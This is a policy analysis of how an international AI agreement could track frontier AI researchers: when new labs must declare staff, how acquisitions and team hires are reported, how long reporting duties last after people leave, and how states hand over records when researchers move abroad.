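These companies are no longer rare. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs" founded over two years, or about one every 25 days, which had raised $23 billion in total. Neolabs are young research companies that often put long-term AI research ahead of products. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), one of the best known, has more than 50 staff, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. If 50 were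 typical, the 29 companies would employ about 1,450 people, equal to more than a quarter of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for the top companies.

The Economist's count of 29 neolabs is only a rough guide to how many companies former frontier staff have founded. Kahn (2026) notes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of the neolabs, but not all. Former staff also found companies that use AI without developing it, and a count of neolabs would leave most of those out. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 29 neolabs had released anything commercial, so a law that covers only developers with enough revenue would probably miss at least 19 of them.

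### Three start-ups and their dates

| Step | Discovery Loop | Ineffable Intelligence | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known founder leaves old employer | August 2026 | Late 2025 or January 2026 | May 2024 |
| Company founded or registered | August 2026 | November 2025 | June 2024 |
| Company becomes public | August 2026 | 30 January 2026 | June 2024 |
| First large funding round | $1.2 billion, announced 2 December 2026 | $1.1 billion, announced 27 April 2026 | $1 billion, within four months of launch |
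| Computing power | In use by December 2026, contract date not public | Google Cloud deal, announced 16 June 2026 | Google chips at first, Nvidia deal on 27 July 2026 |
| Model released | None announced by 2 December 2026 | None reported | None reported |

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le announced Discovery Loop as they left Google. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company received thousands of job applications within a day and held more than 400 interviews before it had an office. By 2 December it had 43 staff, and its AI agents had run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures.

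Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, revealed on 30 January that Silver, who helped create the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had left to start Ineffable Intelligence. But records at Companies House, the British business registry, show that an investor called George Rose set the company up in November 2025 and that Silver became a director only in January. Rose gave up his controlling stake a month later and left the board in July. Kahn reports that Silver does not consider Rose a co-founder. By September the company was using the title "co-founder" for six people who had recently joined, although none of them had founded it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*.

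It had become unclear where one of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, worked. On 27 August Nolan described him as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental. On 7 September Kahn described him as head of the science team at Ineffable.

SSI has been the most secretive of the three. Ilya Sutskever founded it a month after he left OpenAI, and two years later it had no product and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). By then investors had put in more than $3 billion, The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 should let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Globes reported that one of SSI's investors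 then said a first model was days away, but no public release appears to have followed.

### Four possible triggers

An agreement needs a rule for when a new company must declare its staff. Four events could trigger the duty:

- a covered person founds or joins the company;
- its funding passes $100 million;
- it contracts for at least 1,000 H100 chips or their equivalent;
- it starts a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.

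The funding and chip figures are illustrative. The last figure is the limit in the MIRI draft.

The delays below start when the company was founded or, for Ineffable, when Silver became a director. They assume that founders file within seven days and that the reported computing deals were large enough to count.

| Trigger | Discovery Loop | Ineffable Intelligence | SSI | Example of a company caught wrongly |
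|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered person founds or joins | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days | A biology start-up founded by a former laboratory engineer |
| Funding passes $100 million | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months | Up to 4 months | A drug company that needs expensive laboratories |
| Contract for 1,000 chips | Not public | About 5 months | Up to 25 months | A film studio or weather forecaster |
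| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Not public | Not public | Not public, possibly over 2 years | A company training a very large model of proteins |

#### A covered person founds or joins

This is the only trigger that would reliably have worked within days, but its wording matters. A rule that applied only when a covered person registered a company would have missed Ineffable, because Rose registered it. A rule for "founders" would have depended on a title that the company later gave to new recruits. It is safer to require a notice from any covered person who starts work for a new company in any capacity. Ineffable's delay would be longer if Silver began work there before he became a director. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, citing the Financial Times, dates his departure from DeepMind to late 2025.

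Such a broad rule would cause many false alarms. According to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026), Oriol Vinyals also joined a venture fund set up by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but a fund does not train models. The rule would also have to exclude investing altogether. More than 200 individuals, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, invested in Discovery Loop, and inspectors would learn nothing about who works there from a notice by each investor.

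The trigger also fails when none of the founders is already a covered person. A group of professors or recent graduates who have never worked at a declared laboratory could start a serious project without setting it off.

#### Funding passes a set sum

Companies have tended to raise large funding rounds three or four months after they start. Stanciuc reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion four months after its founding. Discovery Loop would have hired 39 people beyond its four founders and run thousands of experiments before it had to declare anyone.

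The right funding threshold is also hard to choose. Mistral's founders, one of whom came from DeepMind, raised €105 million in their first round in 2023, according to The Decoder. Three years later, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that the start-up was seeking up to $700 million, about six times as much. A threshold of $500 million would suit today's market but would have excluded Mistral's first round.

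The more serious weakness of a funding threshold is that it would miss secret government projects, which have no investors. If a ministry moved thirty researchers into a new institute and paid them from its own budget, the institute would never reach the threshold. The rule would work best on companies that announce their funding, which inspectors could already find through the news.

#### A contract for computing power

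A chip contract is better evidence of a company's plans than its bank balance, but it can come late. Ineffable announced its Google Cloud deal seven weeks after its funding. Kahn dates the announcement to July, but it almost certainly came in June, because Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, and Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, both covered it on 16 June.

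How soon a new company is declared depends heavily on the threshold, as SSI shows. SSI used Google's chips before it turned to Nvidia, so a low threshold might have caught it early. A threshold that it passed only with the Nvidia deal would have left it undeclared for about 25 months. Discovery Loop may have passed a threshold much sooner, because it built software for scheduling work across a cluster within days of launching and so presumably had chips by then.

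An advantage of this trigger over a rule about founders is that a cloud provider can also report the contract, whether or not the customer's staff have ever appeared on a declaration. But it would cover companies that rent chips to render films or forecast the weather, and miss research that needs only a few chips.

#### A large training run

Requiring a declaration only when a company starts a large run would wrongly include very few companies, but it would leave inspectors little time to act. A company that filed on the first day of a run on 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI limit about 29 days later. Inspectors would also learn who was on the team only after it had finished the research that made the run worth starting.

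Some companies might never start a run large enough to fall under supervision. Discovery Loop plans to automate machine-learning research by running thousands of experiments in parallel. If 5,000 experiments used 2 × 10²⁰ operations each, they would use 10²⁴ in total, but each would be one-fiftieth the size of the smallest run that the MIRI draft places under supervision. An agreement could count related runs together, but someone would first have to know that one company was behind them all.

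### A quick notice and a later decision

No single trigger is both fast and selective, but a two-step process could combine the advantages of several triggers. A covered person who joined a new company would file within seven days, giving the company's name, workplace and general purpose. The national authority would then have perhaps 14 days to decide whether the company was a covered project. A contract for 1,000 chips or a large training run would automatically make the company a covered project, whoever had founded it. News of a large funding round would give the authority reason to ask questions.

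All three start-ups would have been easy to classify from their declared aims. SSI aims to build superintelligence, Ineffable to build a system that learns from its own experience and could surpass people, and Discovery Loop to automate AI research. Silver would have filed by early February 2026, and the authority would have decided by the end of that month, about two months before the funding announcement.

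A former laboratory engineer who founded a biology company would file the same notice. If the company planned only to design enzymes, the authority would record that and ask for no staff list. The MIRI draft would still cover the engineer, because it provides for monitoring people who used to work on restricted topics, but it would not cover the engineer's colleagues.

Exempting biology companies from the first notice would be a mistake, because some of them employ AI researchers. BioNTech, a biotechnology company, bought the AI company InstaDeep in 2023. Alexandre Laterre, InstaDeep's former head of research, is now one of the six later co-founders of Ineffable, which wants to build superintelligence. If he had been a covered person, an exemption for biology companies could have ended his record three years before he joined Ineffable.

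A founder who lied about the company's purpose would pass the first step. The chip contract would then be the main safeguard, but a company whose research needs little hardware would sign one late or not at all. The authority would at least know where the founder claimed to work, and inspectors could visit.

### The burden on founders

Founders could fairly object that early registration favours incumbents. Google has lawyers and a personnel department, while a new company may have only two people and could be fined for missing a deadline before it has any revenue.

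The paperwork would be light for the companies that have attracted the most attention. Discovery Loop's 39 recruits would have meant two or three hiring notices a week. At 15 minutes each, all 39 notices would have taken about ten hours, for a company that had raised $1.2 billion. A start-up with no money would find this a greater burden, but it would also have fewer people to report. The authority could waive fees for small companies and give a warning for a first late notice.

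Exempting small companies would remove the burden but also most of the benefit, since the other checks tend to miss small groups of experts. Waiting for approval would burden a company far more than sending a form. If the authority took three months to license each start-up, incumbents would have three more months to recruit its founders. The rule should therefore let people start work first and report it within a week.

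Secrecy is the better argument for the founders. A new company's whole value may lie in one idea, and under the MIRI draft, both the American and Chinese governments would receive declarations. SSI says little publicly about its research, and Exame reports that Nvidia invested only after receiving "rare access" to it. A founder's notice should give a broad category of work and leave out the method. The authority should also keep the notice hidden from the founder's old employer until the company goes public. It can do this because it matches the two notices itself.

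Former employers may already know a good deal about the new companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested in Discovery Loop and SSI, and Google took part in Ineffable's first funding round. Founders who accept money from an incumbent cannot easily claim that a short confidential form would give that incumbent an advantage.

Governments also invest in start-ups. The state-owned British Business Bank put $20 million into Ineffable, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*, so Britain could hardly claim after April 2026 to be unaware of the company. But a state that owns part of a company also has a reason to describe the company's work as harmless, so the verifying body should be able to challenge a decision to leave a start-up off the list.

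Registering founders once would not be enough, because they also leave their companies. SSI's chief executive left for Meta in 2025, and Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, Axios reports.

### Hiring a team without buying its company

Sometimes a large company hires most of a start-up's staff and pays to license its technology, but leaves the start-up in existence. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, which had built its own language models. In August 2024 Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, whose co-founder Noam Shazeer had left Google in 2021. He returned to Google with part of his research team and stayed for nearly two years before leaving for OpenAI.

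A declaration of organisations would handle these deals badly. It would still list Inflection after the company's leaders and most of its staff had gone to Microsoft, and it would not show that Microsoft had gained a complete team at once. A register of people would record the moves, but as dozens of separate hires and departures. Until inspectors worked out that these belonged to one deal, the departures from Inflection would look like the disappearance of a team.

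### Purchases and mergers

When one company buys another outright, the staff may keep the same contracts, desks and managers. Nobody has left or joined, so no individual notice is due, but a different company can now decide what they work on and which chips they use. Recent outright purchases include SpaceX's of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Nvidia's of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

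The buyer may also be new to the list, since a company that develops no AI could become responsible for a covered project on the day it completes a purchase. The agreement should make the buyer responsible for the project's declaration from that day, even if it doesn't move the staff.

When two covered projects merge, each may file a final list and the combined company a new one, and a poorly designed database will then show every employee twice. Giving each person a permanent number would prevent most of these duplicates. Each project needs a permanent number too, so that the register can close the two old entries and link them to the new one. Otherwise a company could break the link to its earlier records by changing its name.

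### What one bulk notice must contain

A single notice from both companies could cover any of these deals. It would include:

| Part of the notice | What the companies report |
|---|---|
| Organisations | The number of each company or project, and who controls it before and after |
| Type of deal | Team hire, licence, purchase or merger |
| Dates | When they signed, when control changed and when staff started their new work |
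| People | The personal number of every covered person at the old company, with one outcome each: moved, stayed, or left for somewhere else |
| Work and place | Any change in a person's category of work or workplace |
| Assets | Who now controls the chips, models and training code |
| Records | Who keeps the old company's staff files and answers questions about them |

The list of people has to start with everyone at the old company. Suppose a start-up has 70 covered staff, and a larger company hires 55. Ten stay and five leave for other jobs. If the larger company reported only its 55 recruits and the start-up reported nothing, 60 of the 70 names on the start-up's old list would be out of date. The verifying body could account for 55 of them from the larger company's notice, but not for the other five, whom it most needs to ask about.

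The groups in a complete notice must add up to the total, here 55 + 10 + 5 = 70. The authority can compare that total with the start-up's last declaration and treat the five people who left like anyone else without a new employer on file. Under the register described earlier, in which both companies and the employee report each move, the same deal would need 230 notices, four for each person who moved and two for each who left. The bulk notice replaces them with one document of 70 lines. Each employee should still receive a copy of their line and be able to correct it.

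The seven-day deadline should run from the day people start work or the day control changes, whichever comes first. Large acquisitions can take months to complete, and staff often leave before then, so a list compiled at signing would be out of date by completion. In a team hire, the researchers may move within days, long before the companies settle the details of the licence. The companies could then file the names first and add the other details later.

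A dishonest company could also use a bulk notice to hide staff from the authority. Three researchers marked "left for somewhere else" would attract little attention among several hundred changes. The authority should follow up on everyone marked this way, and inspectors should ask to meet, at the new workplace, a random sample of those marked "moved".

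## Whether reporting duties follow people after they leave

A researcher who leaves frontier AI for a bank, a university or a year of travel no longer appears on any covered project's staff list. Under the register described earlier, the national authority would wait 30 days after the departure and then ask where the researcher had gone. It could keep asking only if the agreement created a continuing obligation, meaning a reporting duty or restriction that still binds a person after they leave a covered project. Article IX of both treaty drafts would cover former researchers but sets no time limit.

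### Secrecy, work restrictions and reporting

Three easily confused duties can continue after someone leaves a job. A duty of secrecy forbids them to share what they learned. A work restriction forbids them to take certain jobs. A reporting duty lets them take any lawful job as long as they say where it is.

Like any former employee, John Jumper may not hand over Google's trade secrets after leaving the company, and he reportedly cannot start at Anthropic before 2027. But he does not have to register the new job with an AI authority, and outsiders know about it only because it made the news.

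A personnel declaration requires only a duty to report, not a restriction on later work. A yearly form takes minutes, whereas a work restriction can take a year out of someone's career, so a state could justify a reporting duty that lasts much longer. In practice, governments often impose the two together, and a person who would happily fill in the form may refuse to accept both.

### The case for a continuing duty

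Researchers take their know-how with them when they leave, so a team can resign and regroup. Suppose a government wants a small secret team and recruits twelve researchers from four laboratories. They resign one at a time over a year, and each tells the authority that they are taking a break, as many honest leavers would. If the duty to report ends there, the authority closes their records and nobody has to lie again. If they must instead confirm their situation every year, the government has to invent a job or an extended break for each of them, and inspectors can ask to meet them at the places they have named.

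Inspectors may also need former staff as witnesses. At OpenAI's departure rate, 13 per cent of the people who saw something at a laboratory would have left within a year. Those who leave no longer depend on the laboratory for their pay, so some may talk more freely than the colleagues who stayed. Inspectors need a way to find these people in order to interview them.

Staying in contact would also help honest researchers. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a domestic agency tells researchers in neighbouring fields which kinds of work the treaty restricts. Those categories would change over time, and someone who left a laboratory three years ago could unknowingly break a new rule if the agency had no current address at which to warn them.

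### The case against

The main objection is that the duty would fall mostly on people who have done nothing of interest since they left. An engineer who spent 18 months at a laboratory in their twenties might still be reporting jobs at 60. The form would be short, but the government would have a lasting record of where thousands of specialists work. It could also prosecute a critic who filed the form late.

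Some people would avoid the field to escape the reporting duty. Drafters who want less frontier research might welcome that, but the duty would also discourage safety researchers and auditors, who often need to work inside the same laboratories. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, but a yearly form would probably deter few people, while a form backed by prison sentences and a ban on working for certain employers might deter many.

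Then there is the size of the list. A duty with no end date adds names every year and removes almost none.

### How fast the list would grow

At OpenAI's departure rate, a group of 5,000 would lose 700 people a year, and about 280 of them (40 per cent) would not go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the group stays at 5,000 and each year's 280 neither join another covered company nor return, a duty lasting T years after departure would eventually put 280 × T former staff on the register. The table applies the same 40 per cent to the other two departure rates.

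| Departure rate | People leaving covered work each year | Former staff listed: one-year duty | Three-year duty | Ten-year duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Anthropic) | 80 | 80 | 240 | 800 |
| 14% (OpenAI) | 280 | 280 | 840 | 2,800 |
| 24% (DeepMind) | 480 | 480 | 1,440 | 4,800 |

A ten-year duty at DeepMind's rate would nearly double the list. These figures are probably somewhat high, because some of the 40 per cent who did not join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI went to other companies that an agreement might cover, and some people who leave will come back.

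The extra work would be noticeable but manageable. If 2,800 former staff each confirmed their details once a year, the authority would receive about 11 forms each working day, in addition to the 19 notices a day it would receive if people were hired and left at OpenAI's rates.

For a while, growth in the industry keeps the number of former staff small relative to current staff. If covered staff kept increasing at OpenAI's pace, everyone who had left in the past ten years would equal only about 8 per cent of the current workforce. An agreement that restricted frontier research would have the opposite effect. If half of the 5,000 covered staff left in the first year and nobody replaced them, the register would have as many former staff as current ones, and few of those who left would have another covered project to join. A one-year reporting duty would end for all 2,500 by the end of the second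 year, when unemployed specialists might be easiest to recruit for a secret project.

### Former American intelligence staff

The United States already has a reporting duty with no end date. Under the original rule, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, staff with access to certain intelligence secrets had to report work for a foreign government for up to two years after leaving. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now requires former holders of designated intelligence posts to report such work when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards, however long ago they left. The duty covers only work related to security, intelligence or the military, including work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances.

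The same law also bars these people from taking such jobs for any foreign government within 30 months of leaving, and from ever taking them for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to five years, but the 30-month period pauses during the waiver. For someone who received a one-year waiver on the day they left, the restriction would therefore end 42 months after leaving. Anyone who knowingly breaks the restriction or fails to report faces up to five years in prison. Anyone who fails to report or reports falsely also loses their security clearance.

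Congress and the agencies took some care to warn people before binding them. Staff must sign an agreement to report as a condition of employment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* gives them between 30 and 60 days after the written notice to opt out of a designated post and its restrictions. The permanent ban that Congress added in December 2022 applied only to people who still held such a post after the new regulations came out. An AI agreement that covered everyone who had worked on restricted topics would bind people who left the field years before anyone drafted it, without offering them a choice.

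There is little evidence of compliance. Each year the Director of National Intelligence must certify to Congress that, as far as agency heads know, all former employees in these jobs are complying. This certificate cannot reveal a person who took a foreign job and told nobody. Most former staff never have anything to report, so an agency that hears nothing can't tell whether someone is complying or hiding a job. An AI register could avoid this problem by requiring everyone still under the duty to file a confirmation each year, even if nothing had changed.

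### People who handled state secrets in China

China combines all three duties. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) compares the current law with the version it replaced. People who leave a post with access to state secrets enter a restriction period, during which they may not take jobs that break the rules. The revised law also limits their travel abroad during this period. Their duty of secrecy continues after the period ends.

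The length of the restricted period after someone leaves depends on their access to secrets. According to *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* (谢, 2021), a Chinese law journal article, it is two to three years for core staff, one to two years for important staff and six months for the rest. The State Council's regulations implementing China's State Secrets Law, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (国务院, 2024), require the employer to set the period before the person leaves, recover secret documents and cancel the person's access to secret systems.

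Under the system 谢 describes, leavers must also tell their old employer where they are going. The employer then asks the local secrecy authority to work with labour offices and the police to supervise them. If the person is only on secondment, the host organisation takes over. At one university, 南昌航空大学, *涉密人员保密管理规定* (2018) counts leavers whose period has not ended as covered staff and keeps them under the same level of management as before. An AI register with a continuing duty would do something very close to this.

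People who resign to take a better job appear to comply poorly. 谢 writes that they rarely keep the promises they sign, although he gives no rate. His main example is a rocket engineer named Zhang, who left a state institute in Xi'an for a private company that raised his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. The institute said he owed a two-year restriction period and applied to an arbitration panel to make him come back and serve it. In 谢's view, the institute had misunderstood the rule, which does not require people to spend the period with their old employer.

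The article blames the design of the system more than the individuals. The employer sets the length of the period and the list of forbidden jobs, so it has a reason to make both long. In 2021 the secrecy rules also provided no compensation for lost opportunities, while Chinese employees under ordinary non-compete agreements were paid. The revised law provides for benefits or compensation when secrecy rules limit a person's rights. Employers must report serious breaches to the secrecy authority, which can take action with other departments. It is unclear whether payment has made people more willing to comply.

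Under an AI agreement, someone other than the employer should decide how long the reporting duty lasts after staff leave. An AI laboratory would have mixed motives, since a long duty might discourage staff from leaving but also make recruiting harder.

### Former brokers

American brokers have a narrower obligation when they leave the industry. FINRA's *Retention of Jurisdiction* gives the regulator two years after a person's registration ends to file a complaint about earlier conduct. FINRA can also file a complaint if the person refuses to provide information it requests while it still has jurisdiction. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved this two-year limit in March 1992, according to FINRA.

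If a firm amends its termination notice within the two years and discloses possible misconduct, the two-year period starts again. JD Supra's *Does FINRA Have Jurisdiction Over Me?* explains that this can extend FINRA's jurisdiction to nearly four years, and that FINRA may use the extra time to pursue unrelated conduct it already knew about.

FINRA's rule does not require former brokers to report a new job, so it is a better model for interviewing former staff than for tracking them. An AI agreement could likewise require staff to answer inspectors' questions about their old work for two years after they left, whether or not it recorded where they worked next. FINRA can bar someone from the industry, but this matters much less to people who have retired than to those who hope to return, and a ban under an AI agreement would have a similar limit. The rule does not show how many former brokers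 cooperate.

### Soviet weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, whose original parties were Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Union, relied on money instead of legal duties. From 1994 it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not need to sell their skills to other governments. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that foreign donors had put about $1 billion into the programme and that it had given tens of thousands of experts in nuclear, chemical and biological warfare a chance to do civilian work.

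A scientist who wants a grant has to say where they work and what they are working on, so the donors could keep in touch with people whom no foreign government had the power to register.

Early assessments were favourable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre had improved international security. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credited it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home in peaceful research. But counting the scientists who stayed does not establish how many would have left without the grants.

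Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, came closer to testing this by asking Russian scientists directly. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. It missed many of the people with the most dangerous nuclear knowledge because Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey. What people say they would consider is also weak evidence of what they would do.

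The centre lasted in Moscow only as long as Russia wanted it. According to Schweitzer (2012), Russian spokesmen began to say around 2006 that the work of redirecting weapons scientists was complete, and Russia gave notice of its withdrawal in July 2011. A personnel agreement that depended on foreign grants would face the same risk.

It would also cost far more at today's salaries. Each of Meta's largest reported pay packages, worth $300 million over four years, equals almost a third of what the ISTC's donors spent in total. Grants would become more realistic if an agreement closed the projects that pay such sums, because researchers would then have fewer competing offers.

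### Non-compete clauses at AI companies

AI companies already restrict some former staff, but the rules depend heavily on where people work. DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly restricts some former staff for six to 12 months. English courts can enforce such restrictions if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs.

California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession. Lilian Weng could therefore go straight from Thinking Machines Lab back to OpenAI. The law makes an exception for people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a start-up may have to stay out of the market while the company's engineers can join a competitor immediately.

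Chinese law takes a middle course. 谢 explains that a non-compete agreement can last up to two years. If the contract sets no payment, a worker who has honoured the agreement can claim 30 per cent of their previous average salary for each month.

A state could not rely on any of these clauses to keep its declaration current. They bind people to companies, which can waive them, and they usually permit work outside the companies' own market. A secret government institute might not count as a competitor. However, California's rule would not obviously block a reporting duty, because it concerns contracts that keep people out of work. A law implementing the agreement would let people take a new job and require only that they report it.

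### How long frontier knowledge stays sensitive

The length of a continuing duty should depend partly on how long former staff know something that others do not. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. DeepMind is willing to pay some researchers not to work for up to a year, which suggests a slightly longer period.

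Each of these measures has a bias. The embargo applies to work that DeepMind is willing to publish eventually, and the company may keep its most valuable methods secret for much longer. An open model can match a closed one without using the same methods. Non-compete periods also deprive a rival of a talented employee, and a company may find that worth paying for even if the employee's knowledge is out of date.

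The pace of algorithmic progress is another rough guide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to get the same result falls by a factor of three each year. Someone who relied on the methods they knew when they left would therefore need three times as much computing as the leaders after one year, and 27 times as much after three. On this evidence, most specific methods lose their advantage within a year or two.

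An effective agreement would keep former researchers' knowledge current for longer. If it stopped frontier research and limited publication, the methods people knew on the day it took effect would remain the best available. A researcher who left in the first month could still be close to the frontier five years later. Estimates from today's race of how long knowledge stays current are therefore a minimum for a strict agreement.

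General skill also lasts longer than any one method. An experienced researcher knows how to keep a large training run stable and which experiments are worth the computing time. After a few years away, they could catch up on published methods much faster than a newcomer could develop that judgement. The ISTC's donors evidently thought nuclear expertise lasted, since they were still paying for civilian research more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

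### Three rules for ending the duty

A fixed term is the simplest rule. Everyone would know the end date, and one year would cover founders who start companies as quickly as Ilya Sutskever and Weng did after leaving OpenAI. But the twelve researchers in the secret team could just wait out the year, and a government planning a project lasting many years could easily afford to pay them to do nothing until then.

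Setting the length of the duty by level of access would place the burden on fewer people at any one time. Suppose that, of the 280 people who leave covered work each year in the example above, 28 have a three-year duty, 84 have a two-year duty and 168 have a six-month duty. The register would then hold 336 former staff at any time (84 + 168 + 84), compared with 840 if everyone had a three-year duty.

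Grading the staff would be difficult, as it would be with a shorter deadline for leading researchers, but objective criteria would help. American agencies decide which posts to designate partly by whether a person has continuing access to sensitive programmes or received only a single briefing. An AI agreement could similarly use regular access to the training code or finished model of a frontier system as a criterion. The verifying body could keep confidential the date when each person's reporting duty ends.

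Under a dormant duty, people who left frontier work, for example to become teachers or bankers, would file nothing unless they returned to it or joined a new company that might do it. This would fix a weakness in the rule for start-ups, which applies only if at least one founder is a covered person. Founders who had left their laboratories five years earlier would still have to report.

A dormant duty would do little to expose the secret team, because nobody would ask its members where they were. It would also require people to recognise that their new work counted as restricted research, which could be difficult if the definition had changed since they left.

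The best arrangement is probably two years of active reporting followed by a dormant duty. Two years is longer than DeepMind's reported non-compete periods and matches FINRA's limit for former brokers. At OpenAI's departure rate, about 560 people would be in the active stage at any time. They would report each new job and confirm their details once a year. Anyone who moved to another covered project would return to the list of current staff. 谢 proposes a similar rule for Chinese state companies, where a person who transfers to another secret post would usually need no restriction period because the new employer takes over responsibility.

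An active stage of two years suits the present pace of research. If the agreement slowed that pace, the verifying body might need a longer one, but the text should state a maximum so that people know it before they take a job. It is harder to justify including people who left before the agreement took effect. A state could apply only the dormant duty to them, so they wouldn't have to report anything unless they came back.

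### Privacy and old entries

A dormant duty reduces paperwork but leaves the privacy problem, since the authority has to keep a record of who owes it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased, unless the law requires the organisation to keep it. The principle is sensible to adopt even though governments might argue that a register for a security treaty falls outside these rules.

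When the active stage ends and a person's duty becomes dormant, the authority could delete most of their record, including their current employer, their workplace and the history of their jobs outside AI. It would keep their permanent number, identity and dates of covered work so that it can recognise them if they return. These details would reveal little more than a line on a CV does.

Deleting old staff lists could make it harder for inspectors to investigate a violation that happened years earlier. A cheating government could also destroy incriminating records and say that privacy law required it. If a company had sent the verifying body a cryptographic commitment to a staff file, the commitment would be useless once the file was gone. The agreement should therefore fix the deletion date in advance, apply it to everyone and suspend it for records needed in an open investigation.

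Copies held by foreign governments are a more serious problem. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both hold declarations, and neither could confirm that the other had deleted anything. A researcher who left the field in 2028 might still be in a foreign intelligence service's files in 2058. The only dependable protection is to send less information. For former staff, the national authority could keep the employer and address to itself and tell the verifying body only that the person had confirmed their details on time. Inspectors could request the employer and address when they wanted an interview, and could meet a random sample of former staff each year to check that the confirmations were true.

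## Moves abroad and into government work

A French engineer might live in Zurich, work for an American laboratory and run her experiments in a Norwegian data centre. All four states might declare her, or each might leave it to the others, so that nobody does. An agreement therefore has to give one state the main duty to declare each researcher.

### Which state declares

Governments generally know who their citizens are, which is a reason to have each one declare its own. But France might never hear that a French citizen working in Switzerland had changed employers, and it couldn't send inspectors into an office there. Citizenship can also change while the job stays the same. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, explain that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one, and they warn that some people go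 on using both identities. Under a citizenship rule, such a person could drop off China's list or seem to belong on two lists.

The United States could order the laboratory's headquarters to hand over its staff files, but it has no power to open the Zurich office to inspectors. Norway could learn which account ran the experiments, but perhaps little about the person who used it.

Switzerland is the best placed of the four countries to declare her because it holds her residence and tax records and can admit inspectors to her workplace. The main duty to declare a person should therefore fall on the state where that person normally works. The United States would still count her in the laboratory's total, under the same permanent number and with a note that Switzerland declares her. A stay of more than 30 days at a workplace in another country would count as a move, and shorter trips would need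 no notice.

This rule needs a fallback for states that have not joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead a coalition that other countries join over time, so at first many foreign offices of American companies might be in countries outside the agreement. In those cases, the company's home state would have to declare the people who work there.

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind in late 2024 to open OpenAI's Zurich office, and in June 2025 all three joined Meta. OpenAI and Meta are both American, and the researchers could move between them without leaving Zurich. If Switzerland had been a party, it would have forwarded 12 notices, four for each person, and the United States would have moved three people from OpenAI's total to Meta's. If Switzerland had stayed out, the United States would have had to collect all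 12 notices from the two companies' foreign offices and from three people living outside its jurisdiction.

### How a handover would work

When someone's workplace moves from one member state to another, the two states and the verifying body would go through five steps:

1. The researcher and the old employer report the departure to the first state within seven days, with the destination country if they know it.
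2. The first state sends the verifying body an exit notice.
3. The researcher and the new employer report the hire to the second state within seven days of the first day at work, and that state sends an entry notice with the same permanent number.
4. The verifying body compares the numbers and dates. If they agree, it links the old entry to the new one.
5. If no entry notice arrives within 30 days of the departure, the verifying body asks the first state what it knows about the person's plans and the second whether the person has arrived. Each has 14 days to reply.

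As with moves inside one country, most unmatched notices would have innocent explanations. The verifying body should worry more when the first state reports that a researcher has left for a particular country and that country denies any knowledge of them. Flight and border records would often settle whether the researcher went there.

Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent would have tested the procedure between the two states that matter most. The press reported in September 2025 that he had joined Tencent, and the company announced him as its chief AI scientist in December. If he had started by the middle of September, China's entry notice would have been due that month, more than two months before the announcement. The notice would be confidential, so Tencent could still have kept the hire out of the news until then.

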